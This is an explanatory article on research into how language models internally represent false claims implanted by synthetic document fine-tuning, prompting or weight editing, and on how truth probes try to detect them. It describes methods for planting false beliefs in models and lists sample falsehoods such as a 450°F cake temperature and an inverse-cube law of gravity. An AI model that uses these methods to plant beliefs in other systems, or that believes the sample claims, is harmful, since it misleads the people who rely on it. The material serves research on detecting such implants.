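# How language models internally represent implanted beliefs compared with genuinely learned ones

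## How a false claim is implanted and how a truth probe reads it

An implanted claim is a statement, usually a false one, that researchers train a language model to assert. A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Most of what it can state about the world comes from pretraining, a long first round of training on text gathered largely from the web. Fine-tuning, a shorter second round, can override some of that material. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), Slocum, Minder and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B on thousands of invented documents in which professional bakers recommend heating the oven to 450°F for a cake, instead of the usual 350°F. In a sample answer they published, the fine-tuned model used the wrong temperature in a rough estimate several steps removed from any recipe.

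Different changes inside the model could produce that behaviour. The model may now store 450°F the way it stores the capital of France, a genuinely learned belief from pretraining. Or it may still store the reference claim, the true statement about 350°F, and have only learned to state something else. Researchers try to distinguish these cases by examining the numbers the model computes while it processes the claim. They usually use a truth probe, a small classifier trained to tell true statements from false ones using only those numbers.

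### Activations and directions

A model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Each token gets a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and the vector passes through a stack of layers that each add something to it. In the notation of Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, put into words, one layer computes

new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output

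The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens. The feed-forward part transforms the vector at a single position, and researchers often interpret it as the place where the model looks up facts. The vector at a given layer and token is called an activation.

Each token in these models can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the activation at the end of a sentence can depend on every word before it. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) tested where LLaMA-2-13B stores information about whether a statement is true. They gave the model a prompt that asked it to label the statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada." Then they replaced one activation at a time with its counterpart from the same prompt about Toronto, and measured how far the answer moved from FALSE towards TRUE. The answer shifted when they replaced activations at the city's name, at the end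 of the statement (including its full stop), or at the last token of the prompt, where the model was already forming its answer. Marks and Tegmark interpreted the activations at the end of the statement as the model's summary of whether it was true.

An activation a is a vector in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a direction in that space is another vector, w. The dot product w·a, found by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the results, measures how far a lies along w. If the activations for true statements lie far along some w and those for false statements do not, the model represents truth linearly, at least for those statements.

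It is less obvious why a network trained only to predict text would separate true statements from false ones along a line. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained a one-layer toy model on data in which true statements tend to appear beside other true statements, and false beside false, so telling them apart helps to predict what comes next. The model memorised individual facts within a few steps but took much longer to separate true from false along a line. This is one way the separation could arise, and experiments on pretrained models are consistent with it.

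### Three ways to implant the claim

Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) begins with a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the false claim is true, including its background and consequences. A language model uses this to list types of document (news articles, textbooks, academic papers), then ideas for particular documents, and then writes and revises each one. Slocum and colleagues generated 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each for every claim, and mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages to make the model less likely to bring up the claim in unrelated conversations. For the same reason, they began each synthetic document with a fixed marker and excluded the marker from the training loss. They then trained the model to predict each next token of the mixture, as in pretraining, changing only a small set of added weights. Because the model trained on documents rather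 than conversations, answering a user's question about the claim already requires some generalisation.

Prompting does not change the model's weights. Slocum and colleagues had Claude 4.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, write 20 system prompts (standing instructions that precede a conversation), each as convincing as possible, and kept the one that worked best. A later method combines prompting with SDF. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes fine-tuning a model once on documents about many facts, with each document's fact in a tag at the top. The model should then accept any fact that a user puts in that tag. On some evaluations, this works nearly as well as running SDF separately for each fact, but on others it falls short.

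The third method, AlphaEdit, rewrites weights directly. Fang and colleagues treat one weight matrix W in a feed-forward block as a lookup table. A vector k encoding a subject and a relation ("cake baking", "best temperature") goes in, and a vector v encoding the object ("350°F") comes out, so that Wk = v. An edit adds a matrix Δ, chosen so that (W + Δ)k comes close to the vector for 450°F. To protect other knowledge, they collect the input vectors K₀ for a large sample of other facts and allow only edits with ΔK₀ = 0. Then (W + Δ)K₀ = WK₀, so those lookups give the same results as before.

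Knowledge editing suits a fact of the form "the capital of France is Paris" better than a story. Slocum and colleagues had to break their invented worlds into one-sentence replacements. A short replacement, such as a bare vote count, lost its connection to the rest of the story, and a long one added noise to the vectors that the edit works on. The edited models often learned one aspect of the claim without applying it elsewhere. Models given the claim in a prompt did apply it elsewhere, but often abandoned it when a second model argued against it.

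### How strongly a claim conflicts with prior knowledge

The cake claim is a hard case. Slocum and colleagues sorted the 24 claims in their main experiments by plausibility. Nine are egregious, meaning that they contradict basic knowledge, and these include the cake claim and the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. Five are subtle, meaning that they are technical falsehoods that sound right until checked, such as the claim that Roman concrete heals its own cracks by absorbing methane from the air.

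The remaining ten concern events in the news. Before-cutoff falsehoods contradict reports from the period the model's training data covers. One example is the claim that the golfer Dustin Johnson turned down the breakaway LIV league in 2022. After-cutoff falsehoods concern later events, such as the claim that Syria's Assad government crushed the uprising of December 2024, so nothing in the training data contradicts them.

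These categories are rules of thumb, but they track a measurable quantity: the average log-probability that the unmodified model gives the false option in two-option questions. Slocum and colleagues used it to predict how well SDF would later work, and on most of their measures it accounted for close to 60% of the variation between claims. Asking the model to rate each claim's plausibility from 1 to 10 was less predictive.

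A high score in the after-cutoff category may have little to do with the training. Slocum and colleagues picked surprising real events, and the false version is often that the event did not happen. A model that knew nothing about the event would guess that anyway.

### Two linear probes

To build a probe, researchers run the model on statements whose truth they know, save one activation from each, and look for a rule that separates the two kinds. Logistic regression assumes that the log-odds of a statement being true rise linearly with the activation. With p as the probability of "true",

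log(p / (1 − p)) = w·a + b

Solving for p gives

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·a + b)) = sigmoid(w·a + b)

The sigmoid squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. An optimiser then searches for the w and b that minimise

−Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

where y is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. At each step a statement pushes w in proportion to its current error, p − y. Statements that the probe already classifies confidently and correctly hardly matter, and those near the boundary or on the wrong side of it do most of the work.

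The mass-mean probe of Marks and Tegmark skips the search:

w = mean(true) − mean(false), p = sigmoid(w·a)

One can derive it by supposing that true and false activations form two round clouds, equally common and with unit spread in every direction, around means μ₁ (true) and μ₀ (false). The log-odds that a comes from the true cloud are then half the difference between its squared distances to the two means:

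½|a − μ₀|² − ½|a − μ₁|² = (μ₁ − μ₀)·a − ½(|μ₁|² − |μ₀|²)

Marks and Tegmark always centre their data by subtracting the overall mean. When there are equal numbers of true and false statements, this makes μ₁ = −μ₀, so the last term is zero and only w·a remains.

A small example, with invented numbers throughout, shows the arithmetic. Let activations have two entries. Two true statements give (5, 2) and (3, 4), and two false ones give (3, 0) and (1, 2). The means are (4, 3) and (2, 1), so w = (2, 2). The overall mean is (3, 2), and subtracting it turns the true activations into (2, 0) and (0, 2) and the false ones into (0, −2) and (−2, 0). The true statements then score 4, for a probability of 0.98, and the false ones −4, for 0.02. Without the centring all four would come out above 0.99, false ones included. Now apply the same probe to the two cake claims before and after fine-tuning:

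| Claim (all numbers invented) | Centred activation | w·a | Probability of "true" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350°F, before | (1, 0.5) | 3 | 0.95 |
| 450°F, before | (−0.5, −1) | −3 | 0.05 |
| 350°F, after | (−0.5, 0) | −1 | 0.27 |
| 450°F, after | (0.5, 0.5) | 2 | 0.88 |

Logistic regression and the mass-mean probe can find different directions. In a new set of centred activations, also invented, the true statements are at (3, 2) and (−1, −2), and the false ones are at (1, 2) and (−3, −2). The difference of means is (4, 0)/2 = (2, 0), so the mass-mean probe uses only the first entry and gets two of the four wrong. Logistic regression finds the direction (1, −1) and gets all four right, because subtracting the second entry cancels some other feature, perhaps topic, that moves both entries together. Yet changing a statement from false to true in this example moves only the first entry, so the more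 accurate classifier's direction differs from the truth direction.

Marks and Tegmark tested which probe directions the model uses by adding each one to the activations of false statements and measuring how much the model's answers changed. A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means the model labels false statements TRUE as confidently as it does true ones. For probes trained on statements about cities and tested on Spanish vocabulary, the mass-mean direction scored 0.77 in LLaMA-2-13B and the logistic regression direction scored 0.13. In the 70-billion-parameter model, they scored almost the same, at 0.58 and 0.55.

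### Where truth probes came from

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for a truth direction without telling the probe which statements were true. They answered each question both "Yes" and "No" and searched for a direction that gave the two answers probabilities summing to 1, with a penalty for leaving both at 0.5. The probe answered 71.2% of questions correctly on average, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers. When they began the prompt with wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This was an early sign that a model's activations could still contain the right answer when its output got worse.

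In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) used labelled statements to train a small neural network as a classifier. It had three hidden layers, so it was not limited to a single direction. According to *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), they trained it on five topics and tested it on a sixth. Critics soon found that it failed on statements containing the word "not".

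Marks and Tegmark addressed that objection with simple, uncontroversial statements and their negations. In the larger LLaMA-2 models, probes trained only on comparisons between numbers reached over 95% accuracy on statements about Spanish vocabulary. They also tested whether the probes were only detecting likely wording. Truth and likelihood are negatively correlated (−0.63) for negated statements about cities, and probes trained on likely versus unlikely text did worse than chance on data of this kind. But Marks and Tegmark could not separate "true" from "commonly believed". This limitation matters for the cake example because, in 40,000 documents where every professional bakes at 450°F, the false claim is also what is commonly believed.

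### The implanted belief rate

Slocum and colleagues trained their standard probe with logistic regression on final-token activations from layer 35 of the edited model. The training set held 200 true and false items from DBpedia14, a dataset that sorts real entities into 14 categories such as company, artist or plant. Each item describes an entity, offers two categories and gives one of them as the answer. Marks and Tegmark explicitly excluded correct question answering from their notion of truth, so the two kinds of probe differ somewhat. Slocum and colleagues report that their probe also generalised well to Marks and Tegmark's plain statements.

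They then wrote 40 two-option questions about each implanted claim. Every question yields two texts, one answered with the implanted claim and one with the reference claim, and the probe classifies each text separately. The implanted belief rate is the share of questions on which the probe gets both the wrong way round:

rate = (questions where implanted = "true" and reference = "false") / (all questions)

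In the invented table above, the cake question counts after fine-tuning because the 450°F answer scores 0.88, which is above 0.5, and the 350°F answer scores 0.27, which is below it. If the 350°F answer had scored 0.60, the question would not count, even though the 450°F answer would still have scored higher.

This makes the rate stricter than ordinary accuracy and changes the score expected by chance. A probe that labelled each text by an independent fair coin flip would call the implanted claim true and the reference claim false on ½ × ½ = 25% of questions. If it instead labelled each text true independently with probability q, it would score q(1 − q), which is at most 25% and falls to 0% when the probe calls everything true.

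The two labels may not be independent, though, because the texts share a question. A probe that always labeled one text true and the other false, but chose between them at random, would score 50%. A rate of 40% could therefore be well above chance or below it, depending on how often the probe gives the two texts different labels. Sampling noise adds more uncertainty. With 40 independent questions and a chance level of 25%, the standard deviation is about 7 percentage points, and questions about a single claim are unlikely to be fully independent.

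### What a changed world model and a learned assertion predict

A world model here is the connected body of information that a model uses when it answers, reasons and acts. If SDF changes the world model, the probe should score 450°F as true and 350°F as false however the question is worded, and the change should extend to connected claims, such as what safety rules a commercial bakery needs or how quickly its ovens wear out. A learned assertion is a trained tendency to state the claim without any such change. If SDF produces only a learned assertion, the model should answer 450°F while the probe still scores 350°F as true and 450°F as false, and the connected claims should stay the same.

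Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, wrote training data with roughly these two outcomes in mind. For each of 12 news facts, they produced one dataset by instructing a model to answer according to a false version and never admit that it was false. They produced another by describing a world in which the false version was true, along with its consequences. They removed the instructions before fine-tuning. Models trained on either dataset assert the same false fact, so any difference has to show up somewhere other than in the answer. To look for it, they subtracted the probe's average score for the false statements from its average for the true ones. This measures the size of the gap, while the implanted belief rate is only a count.

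The size matters because training may add the new claim without removing the old one. The probe would then score both temperatures as true. The implanted belief rate would be zero, the same as for a pure learned assertion, even though the probe's score for 450°F had changed.

A flipped score is also limited evidence of belief, because a model that has only learned to assert the claim could produce one too. If w partly tracks which answer the model is likely to give, training the model to answer 450°F will move the score even if nothing else changes. In Marks and Tegmark's transplants, the activations at the last token of the prompt already encoded the coming answer, so a probe placed there would mostly measure the model's output. Reading from an earlier layer, with a probe that has passed tests where truth and likely wording diverge, reduces that risk but doesn't remove it. An unflipped score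 is also ambiguous, because fine-tuning can change the activations enough that a direction found beforehand no longer tracks truth.

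## The view that implanted claims come to be represented as true

The simplest explanation of why SDF works is that it changes what the model represents as true, which in turn changes its answers. On this view, a model trained on the cake documents stores 450°F in much the same way as a fact from pretraining. Researchers who argue for this, most of them working at or with Anthropic, cite truth probes that misclassify implanted claims as true after training. They apply the argument to plausible falsehoods but not to the most blatant ones.

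### The first probe results

Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, turned to probes because their fine-tuned models behaved inconsistently. They had trained Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, on documents in which gravity follows an inverse cube law. The model used this law when given a physics problem, but rejected it when shown descriptions of the inverse cube and inverse square laws and asked which was more likely to be true. They hoped that a measurement from the model's activations would depend less on how they phrased the question.

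They built a mass-mean probe at a middle layer of Haiku from 200 pairs of correct and incorrect translations between English and Spanish. Before using it on implanted claims, they tested it on statements about cities and comparisons between numbers, where its accuracy averaged 95%. For Llama 3.3 70B, they built the probe from DBpedia14 items instead because that probe generalised better.

The test questions came from twelve false claims, four in each of three groups. One after-cutoff claim was that a Jeju Air jet landed safely at Muan airport in December 2024 (it crashed, killing 179 people). One before-cutoff claim was that a Delaware judge upheld Elon Musk's $56 billion pay package. The egregious group included the cake and gravity claims and a claim that a new dwarf planet was discovered in 2024. The dwarf planet claim contradicts much less of what a model has learned than a new law of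 gravity does.

Wang and colleagues ran the probe on each two-option question twice, once with each answer filled in. In both models, the probe labelled many of the reference answers false and many of the implanted answers true. It generally scored the implanted answer higher than the reference answer to the same question. They concluded that, overall, the probe results suggested the models believed the implanted claims.

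These measurements are more lenient than the implanted belief rate. The two separate shares do not determine how often both errors occur on the same question. If a probe labels 80% of implanted answers true and 80% of reference answers false (invented figures), it could make both errors on anywhere from 60% to 80% of the questions.

### Twenty-four claims in Llama 3.3 70B

Slocum and colleagues counted only the questions where both errors occurred. They implanted each of their 24 false claims in a separate model, once with SDF and once with AlphaEdit. They then trained their standard probe from scratch on each edited model and applied it to the paired answers.

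One test question asks for the equation of gravitational attraction, offers the inverse square law as option A and the inverse cube law as option B, and requests only a letter. The two completed texts differ in their last token, "A" or "B", which is where the probe takes its activation. Since the letter itself has nothing to do with gravity, anything the probe detects there about whether the answer is true must come from the model's processing of the question and the options.

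With SDF, the implanted belief rate was high for all but the most egregious claims, so the after-cutoff, before-cutoff and subtle claims mostly passed. AlphaEdit did poorly overall in this study, and Slocum and colleagues do not list it among the methods that pass the probe. Making many differently worded edits for each claim did not consistently improve the edited models' answers. In one exchange about the 2022 vote on abortion rights in Kansas, the SDF model still gave the implanted result, a 52–48 victory for the amendment, after being told that it had been trained on something false. The AlphaEdit model correctly answered that the amendment had lost.

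The comparison with AlphaEdit is useful because the claims and the probing method stayed the same. If the questions were badly written, or the probe failed on unfamiliar subjects, the AlphaEdit models should have produced high rates too. But the AlphaEdit models also tended to give the true answer when asked, so the comparison cannot show whether SDF changed what models believe or only what they assert.

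A high rate is hardest to explain away for ten of the 24 claims, five subtle and five before-cutoff. These include the claims that children dream only in black and white until the age of three or four, and that an advisory committee of the US drug regulator voted 12–0 for the ALS drug Relyvrio. The other 14 are weaker evidence because the model may have assigned high probability to the five after-cutoff claims before any training on them, and the nine egregious claims include the failures. Ten claims in one model is a small sample, though each claim had 40 questions.

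### Why it matters that the reference claim turns false

Slocum and colleagues stress that SDF made the probe label the implanted claims true and also label the reference claims false. The reversal of both labels rules out several less interesting explanations.

Let s be the probe's score, w·a + b, which is positive when the probe labels a text true. For the cake claims, a working probe starts with

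s(350°F) > 0 > s(450°F)

and joint reversal means that it ends with

s(450°F) > 0 > s(350°F)

Suppose that training on 40,000 documents about baking only made the subject more familiar, and that familiarity raises the probe's score. Both answers would then gain the same amount c. If they started at 3 and −3 (invented numbers) and c were 4, they would end at 7 and 1. The probe would label both true, and the question would not count. Or suppose that fine-tuning blurred the difference between true and false in general, multiplying every score by some k between 0 and 1. The scores would move towards zero but keep their signs. The two effects together give

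s → ks + c, with k > 0

and this never changes which of two scores is higher. Neither familiarity nor blurring, nor any mixture of the two in this form, can produce a reversal. Something has to move the two answers in opposite directions relative to each other.

A change in what the model represents as true would do that. It would also explain why the new claim replaces the old one, just as a person who comes to believe that bakers use 450°F normally stops believing that they use 350°F. If the documents had only added an entry to the model's memory, the old claim might have remained alongside the new one.

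A change in the answer the model is likely to give would also move the scores in opposite directions, and the question format makes this explanation hard to rule out. Every question contains both options, and only one can be right. Once the model favours option B, it may therefore treat "A" as a wrong answer, whatever it stores about option A elsewhere. The DBpedia14 items have the same structure, so a probe trained on them could learn to detect whether the given letter matches the option the model favours. On ordinary facts, such a probe would be indistinguishable from one that detects truth.

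Defenders of the view have a partial reply. Wang and colleagues trained their Haiku probe on translations, which had no competing options, and it still tended to favour the implanted answers. Slocum and colleagues' probe also generalised to plain true and false statements. But both groups tested the implanted claims with two-option questions.

Slocum and colleagues also tried a test without visible options. For each claim, they generated 40 short conversations in which the assistant's reply agreed with the implanted claim and 40 in which it agreed with the reference claim. The implanted belief rate for SDF was more moderate than on the two-option questions, but the rate was also high for the original Llama model, which had not been trained on the false claims. Slocum and colleagues suspected that their probe generalised less well to this format. If so, the result is not evidence for or against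 joint reversal.

### Why egregious claims are the exception

To implant an egregious claim, training has to override many related facts as well. Under an inverse cube law of gravity, for example, planets could not keep stable orbits, so the claim conflicts with most of what a model has learned about astronomy. The description of the invented world can resolve some of these conflicts, but the training documents still have to outweigh a large amount of pretraining text.

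Two other results from Slocum and colleagues fit this explanation, though both measure the models' answers, not their activations. On direct questions, support for the more plausible claims was already high after about 10,000 documents, while support for egregious claims kept rising up to 40,000. The variety of documents also mattered for one egregious claim, that code reviewers routinely skip anything below a comment telling them to ignore it. When Slocum and colleagues kept the amount of training fixed but cut the number of different documents from 40,000 to 2,000, the share of answers supporting this claim fell from 80% to 50%.

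In another test, every document began with a notice stating that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. The notice weakened belief in egregious claims and had little or no effect on belief in the others. A model apparently makes some use of the warning when it has strong knowledge against a claim. Otherwise it absorbs the claim, even though it could easily recognise the warning when asked whether the documents were trustworthy.

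The exception also gives the view some support. In the experiments of Wang and colleagues, fine-tuned models tended to choose the implanted answer over the reference answer in every category, including egregious claims. If a truth probe detected only the answer a model was about to give, egregious claims should have passed it about as easily as the rest, but in the Llama experiment the most egregious ones did not. This suggests that the probe detects something besides the coming answer. However, this comparison combines two studies whose claims only partly overlap. Comparing answers and probe scores question by question within the same models would provide much stronger evidence.

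### Other models

The probe results come from two models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, but behavioural tests cover many more. Slocum and colleagues implanted six claims in Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, and found that larger models adopted the claims at least as readily as smaller ones. Wang and colleagues found that three Claude models of increasing capability believed egregious claims to roughly the same degree. These results make it less likely that SDF works only on weak models, but they don't show what happens to the activations.

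The closest probing work from 2026 addresses a different question. In *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) used SDF to give Qwen3-14B and Llama 3.3 70B hidden behaviours, such as a concern for animal welfare. They trained linear truth probes on unrelated factual statements, then applied them to statements that various things exist. Some of these things were real, such as penicillin, and others, such as a drug called tavoxidine, were invented for the test and appeared nowhere in the training documents.

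In the unmodified Qwen model, the probe rated real things as 30.0 percentage points more likely to be real than invented ones, on average. After SDF, the gap was 9.7 points. In Llama, it fell from 28.6 to 11.1 points. Most of the change in Qwen came from real things, whose average probability fell from 76% to 60%, while the average for invented things rose from 45% to 50%.

This supports part of the view, because SDF alters what truth probes detect in a third model family, Qwen, so the change goes beyond a few memorised answers. It also weakens the evidence from flipped claims. Blurring alone cannot reverse two scores, but it brings them closer together, so a smaller push in opposite directions can reverse them. Some of the high implanted belief rates could therefore reflect a modest change in how the model represents the claim itself, combined with a general loss of separation.

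This problem may be smaller in Slocum and colleagues' Llama models, because each training document begins with a fixed marker. When Nutter and colleagues added a similar marker, the probability that the model assigned to invented things being real fell from 58.8% to 27.7%. They measured this from the model's choice between the words "real" and "fictional", not with a probe.

They also found that fine-tuning can make an existing probe less accurate, which is a reason to train a new one after each edit. A probe fitted to the original Qwen model had an 84% chance of scoring a statement about a real thing above one about a fictional thing, but only a 65% chance on the fine-tuned model. For Llama, the chance fell only from 84% to 82%. Slocum and colleagues avoided this problem by fitting their probe to the edited model.

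A different method, the Jacobian lens, also gives some support for this view in a smaller model. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* reports that after SDF implants a claim in Qwen3-8B, the model no longer internally flags the claim as false.

### From a probe reading to a belief

Slocum and colleagues reason that a model trained to act as if a claim were true, without believing it, would probably represent the claim differently from facts it knows. A probe that classified implanted claims correctly would then show that the model still had access to the truth. In their summary for Anthropic, they add that frequent probe errors on implanted claims would point to genuine belief. On this reasoning, the probe misclassifies the claims about cakes because it correctly detects what the model believes.

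That step depends on a truth probe measuring something the model uses. *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (2026) tests probes against four criteria for belief proposed by the philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein. In large models, the probes separated true from false statements well, and pushing activations along the probe's direction reliably changed what the models did. Probes trained on varied data also found directions that worked across subjects. Coherence, meaning how well a probe's outputs fit together, was only moderate. These results make it more reasonable to treat a probe score as a sign of belief, but they concern truth probes in general, and the score for an implanted claim could still be wrong.

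Slocum and colleagues also cite behavioural evidence. SDF models applied most implanted claims in coding tasks and rough estimates, and defended them over four turns against a second model that argued for the truth. When a reasoning model worked through a question at length, it changed its position in at most 10% of cases.

SDF was also compared with deliberate pretence. A model told to pretend that a false claim was true gave the false answer to direct questions, but was much worse at maintaining it when also told to scrutinise its reasoning. SDF models maintained the claim better, so they were probably not just pretending. The comparison is harder to apply to a trained habit of asserting the claim, because a model with such a habit has no instruction to pretend that it could set aside.

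*How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief*, which replicates some of the results of Wang and colleagues, argues that measurement is the main difficulty. It describes language models as having a collection of belief-like tendencies rather than a crisp belief that a researcher could look up. The Haiku model that used the inverse cube law in a calculation and rejected it in a comparison fits that description. If its tendencies differ so much between contexts, a probe reading from one kind of question may not apply to another.

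Slocum and colleagues tested one such change of context by repeating the standard probe after telling the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer according to what it actually believed. The implanted belief rate fell less for SDF models than for prompted models, which also pass the standard probe. The representation SDF creates is therefore at least more stable under this kind of challenge than one created by a prompt. A stricter test, which used a probe trained on implanted claims, still identified most of the false ones.

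## The view that implanted claims remain a distinct kind, neither plainly true nor plainly false

On this view, the model treats most implanted falsehoods as true in many respects but represents them differently from what it learned in pretraining. Such a claim can pass a standard truth probe and still differ from genuine knowledge along some direction that the probe does not measure. Slocum and colleagues come close to this view when they describe implanted claims that contradict basic knowledge as representationally distinct from genuine knowledge. Their main evidence comes from an adversarial probe, a truth probe whose training data include implanted claims labelled by their real truth value.

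### How the adversarial probe works

Slocum and colleagues implanted 40 claims, 20 false and 20 true, together in one copy of Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller relative of the model in their main experiments. All the claims went through the same SDF pipeline, with 40,000 documents per claim, or 1.6 million in all. The researchers also chose 20 subjects on which they implanted nothing, for a total of 60 domains. For each domain, they completed two-option questions with each of the two options, as before.

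The probe uses activations from layer 15. The researchers tested it on each domain after training it on the other 59. For the test on baking temperatures, for example, the training data included no baking questions, so the probe could not memorise that 450°F is wrong. It could detect that false claim only if the model's activations for it shared a pattern with those for the other implanted falsehoods.

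A standard probe and an adversarial probe can classify the same activations differently. In an invented example, ordinary true and false answers differ only in the first entry of the activation, so a standard probe uses only that entry. The adversarial probe adds the two entries.

| Answer (all numbers invented) | Activation | Standard probe, w = (1, 0) | Adversarial probe, w = (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
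| Ordinary true answer | (2, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| Ordinary false answer | (−2, 0) | −2 | −2 |
| 350°F, after SDF | (−1, 2) | −1 | 1 |
| 450°F, after SDF | (1, −2) | 1 | −1 |

Both probes classify the ordinary answers correctly, but only the adversarial probe gets the cake answers right. This view depends on what the second entry stands for, which could be leftover knowledge that 350°F is correct, a special status for claims of this kind, or a by-product of the training.

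In the real experiment, the adversarial probe labeled most of the false claims as false, but it labeled all of the after-cutoff claims and three of the five before-cutoff claims as true. Claims from a system prompt were labeled true less often. According to Slocum and colleagues, only SDF produced falsehoods that this probe labeled as true.

They describe the claims that passed as linearly indiscriminable from genuine knowledge, meaning that no direction separates the two. But the test shows only that the direction learned from 59 other domains does not pick out the claim being tested, and a different direction still might.

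The comparison with the standard probe is also less direct because the two experiments used different setups. The standard results came from a 70-billion-parameter model trained on one implanted claim at a time, with an equal number of ordinary web pages mixed in. The adversarial results came from an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 40 claims and no web pages, which the researchers left out to save computation. They justify using the smaller model by pointing out that larger models adopt implanted claims at least as readily. If larger models also absorb the claims more deeply, the results from the smaller model could exaggerate how distinct the claims are.

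### What the implanted true claims control for

A probe could separate implanted falsehoods from other statements without detecting truth, for example by detecting that an answer came from synthetic documents. The 20 implanted true claims are there to block this shortcut. The table shows how three simple rules would perform, assuming the training worked and the model knows the facts in the untouched domains.

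| Rule the probe might follow | False claim implanted | True claim implanted | Nothing implanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer from the synthetic documents is false | Right | Wrong | No guidance |
| The answer the model prefers is true | Wrong | Right | Right |
| The true answer is true | Right | Right | Right |

No combination of the two shortcuts can distinguish an implanted false answer from an implanted true one, because both come from synthetic documents and the model prefers both. A probe that succeeds in all three kinds of domain must be using something else.

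*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) states the general principle behind this design, which is that test cases can show what a probe measures only if the candidate explanations predict different results for them. It describes probes that cannot distinguish the truth from the answer a model was instructed to give, because the two coincide throughout the probes' training data. Such probes still do well on new data of the same kind. Adding labelled examples in which the two differ made it possible to recover the truth from the same model's activations.

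Slocum and colleagues also ran their test without the implanted true claims, so that the probe could use traces of synthetic training as well as truth. The probe then detected more of the before-cutoff claims, although two of these kept a substantial implanted belief rate, and all of the after-cutoff claims still passed. SDF therefore leaves detectable traces unrelated to whether a claim is false, and including the true claims had kept the probe from relying on those traces.

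The after-cutoff claims passed even then, which is odd because they came from the same kind of documents as the rest. If a uniform mark left by synthetic training were enough for the probe to detect a claim, it should have detected these too. The signal the probe uses seems to depend partly on what the model knew beforehand, or on how the documents present each claim.

### What the probe's direction consists of

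To find out, Slocum and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite activations as combinations of directions from a large dictionary:

activation ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

The d's are the fixed directions, called features, and the f's measure how strongly each one is present. Training keeps almost all of the f's at zero for any given token. Researchers work out what a feature represents by reading the passages that activate it most strongly.

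For this analysis the researchers trained a mass-mean probe on all 60 domains and took the dot product of its direction w with every feature direction. A positive score means that the feature pushes the probe towards "true", and a negative score means that it pushes the probe towards "false". They then examined the 20 features with the largest scores in either direction. They published examples for six:

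| What activates the feature | Rank by size | Score |
|---|---|---|
| False statements about geography and history | 3 | −0.36 |
| Words for normal or typical cases | 4 | +0.34 |
| Classification labels, especially "true" and "false" | 5 | +0.33 |
| Cautious or traditional choices | 6 | +0.31 |
| Conspiracy theories and unsupported claims | 8 | −0.29 |
| "What if" scenarios that defy physics | 14 | −0.26 |

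Any truth probe should contain some of these features, such as the one for false geography, which responds to an assistant insisting that Toronto is the capital of Canada. The conspiracy feature also makes sense, because a claim such as "the Berlin Wall was a Western fabrication" resembles a conspiracy theory even before anyone trains a model on it. Slocum and colleagues found the features for hypothetical scenarios and for normality more surprising.

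The analysis has two limits. The dictionary came from the ordinary instruction-tuned model, so it probably has no separate entry for anything the fine-tuning created. More importantly, the scores describe the probe's direction, not the activations for the implanted claims, so they show only that the probe would rate anything resembling a hypothetical lower. Finding out whether the claim about 450°F activates the hypothetical feature would require a separate measurement.

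### Hypothetical, or just surprising?

The hypothetical feature is the closest thing in this evidence to a real status between true and false. People can reason about what would follow if gravity obeyed an inverse cube law without believing that it does. If SDF led a model to store claims this way, the model could use them fluently while keeping them separate from its beliefs about the world.

However, the published examples also allow a simpler reading, in which the feature responds to impossibility as much as to supposition and is close to an ordinary feature for falsehood. In three of them, the assistant says that something is impossible. The questions are how much helium would make an elephant float, how long a snail would take to go around the moon, and what would happen to a baseball pitched at 90% of the speed of light.

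The way models use implanted claims also suggests that they don't treat the claims as purely hypothetical. Slocum and colleagues trained models on conversations that began with a system prompt listing false facts and telling the model to pretend they were true. When they removed the prompt, the models no longer asserted the claims at all. The researchers suggest that the training changed how the models role-play but not how they ordinarily answer. Models trained with standard SDF assert and apply their implanted claims without any such prompt, so those claims have a different status from claims a model has been told to pretend are true.

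Slocum and colleagues suspect that the normality features come from the style of the documents. Words expressing surprise appear much more often in the synthetic documents than in ordinary web text, and the fine-tuned models learn to associate the implanted claims with surprise. When the researchers asked these models whether they had any surprising beliefs, the models often named the implanted claim. A probe could rely on the same association by giving a lower score to whichever answer seems less conventional.

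In the cake table, for example, suppose that the first entry measures which answer the model prefers and the second measures how conventional an answer seems compared with the other one. The fine-tuned model prefers 450°F but was trained on thousands of documents that present that temperature as a startling discovery, so its activation is (1, −2). The adversarial probe then gets the cake question right without using any information about truth.

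This can explain the real results only if the documents about false claims express more surprise than those about implanted true claims. That is plausible, because the model that writes the documents knows that bakers don't use 450°F and may present the claim as contrary to expectation. But Slocum and colleagues report a comparison of synthetic documents with web text, not of the two groups of synthetic documents with each other. They advise anyone building test models with SDF to ensure that the documents don't describe the claim as surprising. Repeating the adversarial test with documents that follow this advice would show how much of the distinction depends on style.

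Even then, the difference between surprising and false would not be completely clear. The model might represent 450°F as unconventional because of the synthetic documents, or because it still retains information from the many recipes that list 350°F. In the second case, the normality features would be evidence that the old knowledge had survived.

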